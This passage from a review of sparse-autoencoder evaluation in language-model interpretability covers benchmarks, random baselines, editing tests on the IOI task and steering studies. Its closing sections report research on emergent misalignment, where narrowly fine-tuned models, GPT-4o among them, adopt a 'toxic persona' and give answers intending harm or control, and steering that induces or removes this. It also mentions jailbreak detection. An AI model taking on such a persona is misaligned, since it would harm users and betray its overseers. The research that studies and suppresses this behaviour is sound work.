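The method also requires someone to understand the task first, but SAEs are most attractive for tasks that nobody understands. Makelov and colleagues suggest checking a few attributes in a single location, which takes less work, or generating candidate concepts automatically. If an SAE fails on a well-understood task, there is little reason to trust it on others, but success on IOI would be only weak evidence that it works on unfamiliar tasks.

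### Broader benchmarks and a practical test

Later work moved toward tests that take less effort and cover more concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran eight evaluations on over 200 SAEs of seven types. They cite the supervised dictionaries but consider them hard to scale because each task needs its own expert knowledge. Nanda is a co-author, and the team thanks Makelov in the acknowledgments for help with ideas and code.

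Their results support the complaint about proxies. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, were slightly worse at sparse reconstruction but scored best on five of the eight evaluations. For most other types of SAE, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction but made concepts harder to isolate. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split features into fragments, which would resemble the over-splitting in the IOI task.

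In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Nanda, asked whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to do this, then tested them on new datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) held out of training. They expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

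Probes on SAE latents did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the full activations, which was nearly perfect even on the new data. A probe with one latent couldn't fit the training examples, and one with about 20 latents fit them but generalized clearly worse than the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

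Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. Without knowing how the model represents harmful intent, they can't tell whether this is so or the SAE is bad. The experiment does show that these SAEs were the worse tool for this task. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise reports that SAE probes don't consistently beat simpler baselines.

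All these tests start from a concept that someone can already name. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. As a small example, SAE probes in the DeepMind project quickly exposed formatting differences that revealed which training prompts were harmful. If Peng and colleagues are right, a supervised dictionary can show that an SAE missed a known concept but can't measure much of what makes the SAE useful.

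### Random baselines and synthetic features

A good score also means little if an SAE that has learned almost nothing can achieve it. In a March 2025 update to their blog post about the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs for trained language models with SAEs for models with random weights. The SAEs for trained models generally scored well above the others, except on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether switching off the latents for one category, such as a profession, harms only the classifier for that category. Karvonen and colleagues caution that scores from different models aren't strictly comparable.

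*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and compared fully trained SAEs with baselines whose training was restricted. One baseline kept the SAE's directions at their random starting values. Another let them change but kept their cosine similarity with those values at 0.8 or higher. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability ratings (0.87 against 0.90), on classification using a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

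The second baseline is only partly random, because its directions can still move during training. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions used here would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were fixed, the share of variance that one type of SAE explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

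The classification result is harder to dismiss, because at one sparsity level completely random directions matched the trained SAE's score of 0.70. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

They also tested SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, giving the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%. Nobody knows how closely this setup resembles a language model, but SAEs with equal reconstruction scores can clearly differ a lot in what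 they find. The bias toward common features may have the same cause as occlusion, since capturing features that account for more of the activations reduces the reconstruction error more.

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, used known features to check the benchmark's own measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin trained 35 SAEs on data from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic model with 16,384 known features. Chanin measured the SAEs' true quality by matching their learned directions one-to-one with the true ones and averaging the cosine similarities. SAEBench's TPP measure, at its standard setting, had almost no correlation with this average (−0.03).

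Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. A perfect SAE scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, scores on SCR and a second evaluation both fell during training when 500 latents were switched off. Chanin recommends using neither. Matryoshka SAEs had led on five evaluations, including these two, so the case for that design now depends mainly on the other three.

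The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the original five. Sparse probing classifies text from a few latents. Even this version was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. In the synthetic tests, sparse probing with 16 latents reached over 99% accuracy on single features for almost every trained SAE, which left little room for a perfect SAE to score higher, even though the trained SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

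## What would show that a method can control a model

Another way to judge an SAE is to try controlling a model with it. If the SAE's latents separate the concepts the model works with, swapping a few latents should change one aspect of the model's behavior without affecting the rest. Makelov and colleagues tested this when they evaluated SAEs on the IOI task, and Makelov later returned to it in solo work.

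### Changing one attribute

With a supervised feature dictionary, editing is simple arithmetic. To make the model treat "Mary" as "Mike", Makelov and colleagues subtract one feature from an activation and add another:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mike}}$$

They also run the model on the same sentence with "Mike" in place of "Mary", which produces the activation that the edit is meant to imitate, and patch that activation into the original run. Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the edit and this patch lead to the same next word.

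If both interventions are too weak to change the answer, they agree only because neither had an effect, and the score is artificially high. Makelov and colleagues therefore edit whole groups of heads at once and compare the result with making no edit. Making no edit scored almost as well as the supervised edit for the subject's name, so the main comparisons cover only the indirect object's name and the order of the names.

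SAE edits are less straightforward, because several latents might share the job of representing "Mary", each in different contexts. Makelov and colleagues allow for this by letting the latents vary from prompt to prompt. Let $a_s$ be the activation on the original prompt and $a_t$ the activation on the prompt with the new name. The SAE describes the first with a set of active latents $S$ and the second with a set $T$. An edit removes some latents $R$ from the first set and adds some latents $A$ from the second, changing at most $k$ in total, to get as close as possible to the target:

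$$\min_{R \subset S,\; A \subset T,\; |R \cup A| \le k} \left\lVert a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_t \right\rVert^2$$

Here $u_i$ is a latent's direction, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its strengths on the two prompts. Checking every combination would take too long, so they use a greedy algorithm. The main results use $k = 2$, which removes one latent and adds another, as a supervised edit does.

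### Why the size of an edit matters

The SAE described earlier, with a latent for every combination of two names and an order, can score perfectly on edit accuracy without separating these attributes. Changing "Mary" to "Mike" means removing the latent for "Mary, John, Mary first" and adding the one for "Mike, John, Mike first", which replaces the whole activation. The model still gives the expected answer because the target prompt has the same subject and order, so copying everything from it gives the same answer as changing only the name.

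To catch this, Makelov and colleagues measure how much of the activation an edit replaces. They give each latent a weight according to its contribution to the reconstruction $\hat{a}$:

$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(f_i u_i) \cdot (\hat{a} - b_{dec})}{\lVert \hat{a} - b_{dec} \rVert^2}$$

The weights of the active latents add up to 1. Edit magnitude is the total weight of the latents that the edit removes, which is 1 in the extreme example above.

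A well-targeted edit can still have a large magnitude. If three features at right angles to each other have lengths 3, 2 and 1, their weights are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, so even a perfectly targeted edit of the longest one removes 64% of the reconstruction. Removing that much to change the shortest one would be a sign of overwriting. Makelov and colleagues therefore compare each SAE edit with the supervised edit of the same attribute instead of setting a fixed limit.

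### Choosing latents by fit or by meaning

The optimization above is "interpretation-agnostic" because it picks the latents that bring the activation closest to the target, whatever they seem to mean. In the "interpretation-aware" version, the researchers first give every latent an F1 score for each attribute value. To change "Mary" to "Mike", they remove the active latent that best matches "Mary" and add the one that best matches "Mike".

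This is a harder test because the labels have to describe correctly what the latents do. A latent may be active on exactly the right prompts and still carry only part of the information the model uses. The agnostic version can avoid such a latent because it uses the target activation to choose latents.

Both versions use the target activation to choose which latents to add and how strongly. Someone who already has that activation could patch it in directly, so the test measures how well an SAE divides up the activation more than how useful the SAE would be for steering. A supervised edit needs only the labels and the feature vectors.

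### Results on three tasks

Standard SAEs trained on IOI prompts did markedly worse than the supervised features, and allowing more than two changes helped only slightly. Those trained on web text did worse still. Two newer designs, gated SAEs and top-k SAEs, were competitive with the supervised features, especially when the researchers chose latents by fit. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Top-k SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. Makelov and colleagues set that number to three to match the three IOI attributes.

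They also ran the test on an SAE whose directions stayed at their random starting values, and it did much worse. So on this task, at least, a good control score requires learned directions. This is reassuring because Korznikov and colleagues later found that SAEs with fixed or nearly fixed directions scored close to trained ones on several other evaluations.

The second task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a later year. Makelov and colleagues edited the starting year in the outputs of seven attention heads of GPT-2 small. Swapping two latents of a standard SAE gave the same prediction as patching in the true activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit. For this task they report accuracy but not edit magnitude, and they edit only one attribute. The result is therefore better evidence that the latents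 represent the year than that they separate it from other information.

The third task is closer to how people normally use SAEs. It uses a small model, with 33 million parameters, trained on Tiny Stories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model reads a story of a few sentences about a child who loves an animal and a sport, such as cats and football, which ends "So Tim really loved both". It can continue with either the animal or the sport, so Makelov and colleagues check whether it ranks the right animal above the five others in the dataset, and likewise for the sport.

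When the animal was edited using supervised features, the model ranked the new animal first in 73% of cases, close to the 77.1% it reached with the true activation patched in. The model still got the sport right in 82.8% of cases, compared with 85.5% without an edit. The SAEs were top-k models trained on the same general stories as the language model. Changing even eight of their latents didn't reproduce the full effect.

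These SAEs had 32 or 64 latents active at a time, compared with three in the top-k SAEs for IOI. Each of those three carries a third of the reconstruction on average, so swapping one can change a large part of it. The information about one animal can be spread over many latents when 32 or more are active. The good results on IOI may therefore depend on researchers having fitted the SAEs closely to the task.

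### A second look at the same SAE test

In May 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda concluded that SAEs were less successful than supervised features at controlling the model. The 2025 version of their paper calls the newer SAE designs competitive. The conclusion changed because Makelov searched harder for good SAEs, not because the test became easier. Makelov ran the experiments and reported them in a June 2024 forum post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, written with some feedback from Nanda.

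The post calls the original way of choosing SAEs unfair to them because it relied on general training statistics. Makelov instead trained SAEs with four sparsity penalties for each of about 50 places in the circuit and saved 14 versions of each SAE during training. From the 56 candidates for each place, Makelov picked the one whose edits came closest to the target activations. Gated SAEs chosen this way nearly matched the supervised features in accuracy and sometimes exceeded them, though their edits removed more of the activation. Standard SAEs improved but still clearly lagged behind.

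Picking SAEs by how close their edits come to the target is nearly the same as picking them by the test itself. That's a fair way to find out whether a good SAE exists, but it doesn't show whether someone without the labeled prompts would have found it. Makelov checked how well ordinary training statistics predict success, measured by distance to the target activation rather than by the model's answers. Having fewer active latents predicted success better than preserving the model's performance on the task did.

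In an update to the post, Makelov made the search stricter for top-k SAEs by fixing the number of active latents at three and using only the last stage of training. These SAEs still beat the gated ones in most comparisons. However, the number three came from the supervised analysis, so this search also used knowledge that a researcher wouldn't have on an unfamiliar task.

Choosing latents by their meaning made the edits noticeably worse, which the post calls "the price of interpretability". Gated SAEs were better at editing than standard ones, even though their directions were somewhat less similar to the supervised features. Makelov suggests that the supervised features may miss some structure in the activations. If so, similarity to them is a poor substitute for testing what an edit does.

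The workshop version, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, makes a stronger claim in its title than in its details. Makelov (2024) reports that SAE features perform on par with supervised ones, but also that top-k SAEs "can almost match" them in edit quality. "Almost match" fits the post better, given the larger edits and the loss from choosing latents by meaning.

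### Steering open-ended text

In all these tasks, a single word shows whether the edit worked. When a model writes freely, no single continuation is correct, so researchers need another standard. They usually steer the model by adding a vector to its activations as it writes, and measure how often the intended concept appears and how coherent the text remains. Adding a larger vector tends to make the concept appear more often but the text less coherent, so a method is better only if it improves one measure without worsening the other.

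In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda compared SAE latents with existing steering vectors in GPT-2 XL. A single anger latent was better by this standard than the existing anger vector. The results for weddings were mixed, and the SAE's reconstruction of the wedding vector steered slightly worse than the vector itself.

Makelov, Monson and Adebayo extended this comparison in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation*, using the Tiny Stories models as the simplest setting in which open-ended writing is possible. They built an automatic pipeline that extracts, without labels, steering vectors for concepts in the texts, then looked for SAE latents with similar effects. In a significant number of cases, a single latent balanced success and coherence better than the steering vector did. This is encouraging for SAEs because it shows that a good latent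 often exists for a concept that already has a working steering vector, though it doesn't show that anyone could pick that latent from its description.

### Prompts as a baseline

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this. Wu and Geiger had also written the reply to the patching illusion. The benchmark gives a model ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it toward a concept such as baseball. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction, and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

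Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, and that asking the model to include the concept works much better than changing its activations. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but anyone who wants practical control still has to compare their method with prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels explain much of the poor result. AxBench used latent descriptions written by another language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents in Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches, ranked by a version of the F1 score that heavily penalizes latents for activating on the wrong posts. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA,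 which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. Steering still fell short of prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed more than the labels, though. AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, while they tuned it for each. They also filtered for latents likely to affect the output, then kept only those that best matched the tags. Performance fell only modestly when they removed the filter, so the match with the tags seems to predict what the latents do. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the model understands simple tags better, but steering's ratings for including the concept rose enough to nearly close the gap with prompting.

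Both results can hold, because a latent picked at random with an automatic label is often a poor way to steer, even if one picked with labeled data can work well. Makelov's "price of interpretability" is consistent with this, since the SAEs there contained latents that made good edits but the F1 labels didn't always identify them. A researcher can't tell from either finding whether an SAE will have a usable latent for a concept chosen in advance.

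The evidence on sparsity is less consistent. Jørgensen and Hansen report that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that more interpretable latents tend to steer somewhat better, most clearly in very sparse SAEs. That would fit Makelov's results on IOI. But in their own comparison, sparser SAEs steered about as well as denser ones. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products, because it can confirm what a latent does.

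### Steering GPT-4o toward and away from a persona

Makelov's later work on persona features, with Wang and other OpenAI colleagues, uses steering in this way. The team wanted to explain emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior after narrow fine-tuning.

They trained an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training. They then ran 44 test prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the SAE's latents by how much their activity increased. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 latents by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation at every token, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. For each latent, they limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. A GPT-4o grader counted answers as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people,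 or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

The strongest latent is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Subtracting the direction is better evidence about the mechanism than adding it. Adding a direction can push a model into states it never normally reaches, much as a patch can work through a dormant direction. The latent is more active in the fine-tuned models than it was before fine-tuning, so subtracting it removes something that is present. The SAE also learned the direction without information about misalignment, unlike a direction from DAS. However, the researchers selected it from 1,000 candidates for its effect.

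The increase in the latent's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the fine-tuning datasets the team compared. The activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. But the latent doesn't detect all misalignment. Models that the team fine-tuned on human-written data sometimes gave misaligned and rather incoherent answers with little activity in this latent.

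The evidence for precise control is weaker by the standards of the IOI test. The researchers could in principle have obtained a true target by patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model, then measured how much of the effect the latent reproduced. In the main steering experiments, they compared overall misalignment scores instead. The limit on incoherence plays a role similar to edit magnitude, but a coherent answer can still have changed in unintended ways.

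Tests on a wider range of prompts give some idea of how selective the steering is. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less factually accurate, while a latent for sarcasm did reduce accuracy. Steering with a single latent didn't reproduce any fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behavior, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behavior.

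Simpler methods can control the behavior too. Wang and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones. The resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made misaligned models more aligned. Wang and colleagues also restored alignment by fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%.

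The SAE's advantage was that it helped the team come up with explanations. The texts that activated its latents led them to the idea that the model adopts a bad character, and they found this method quicker than simpler approaches. They also call this a relatively easy case, because they already knew which behavior to look for, a grader could easily detect the behavior, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

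Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later studied four open-weight models and found similar effects, reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. The amplified latents again concerned jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, so the finding isn't peculiar to GPT-4o or to OpenAI's SAE.

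Fine-tuning also suppressed latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI researchers tested such latents by steering with the 1,000 whose activity had fallen most. At every token they added a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, which is a large change. Several of these latents realigned the misaligned models, but many of the most effective ones did little to misalign the original model when subtracted individually.
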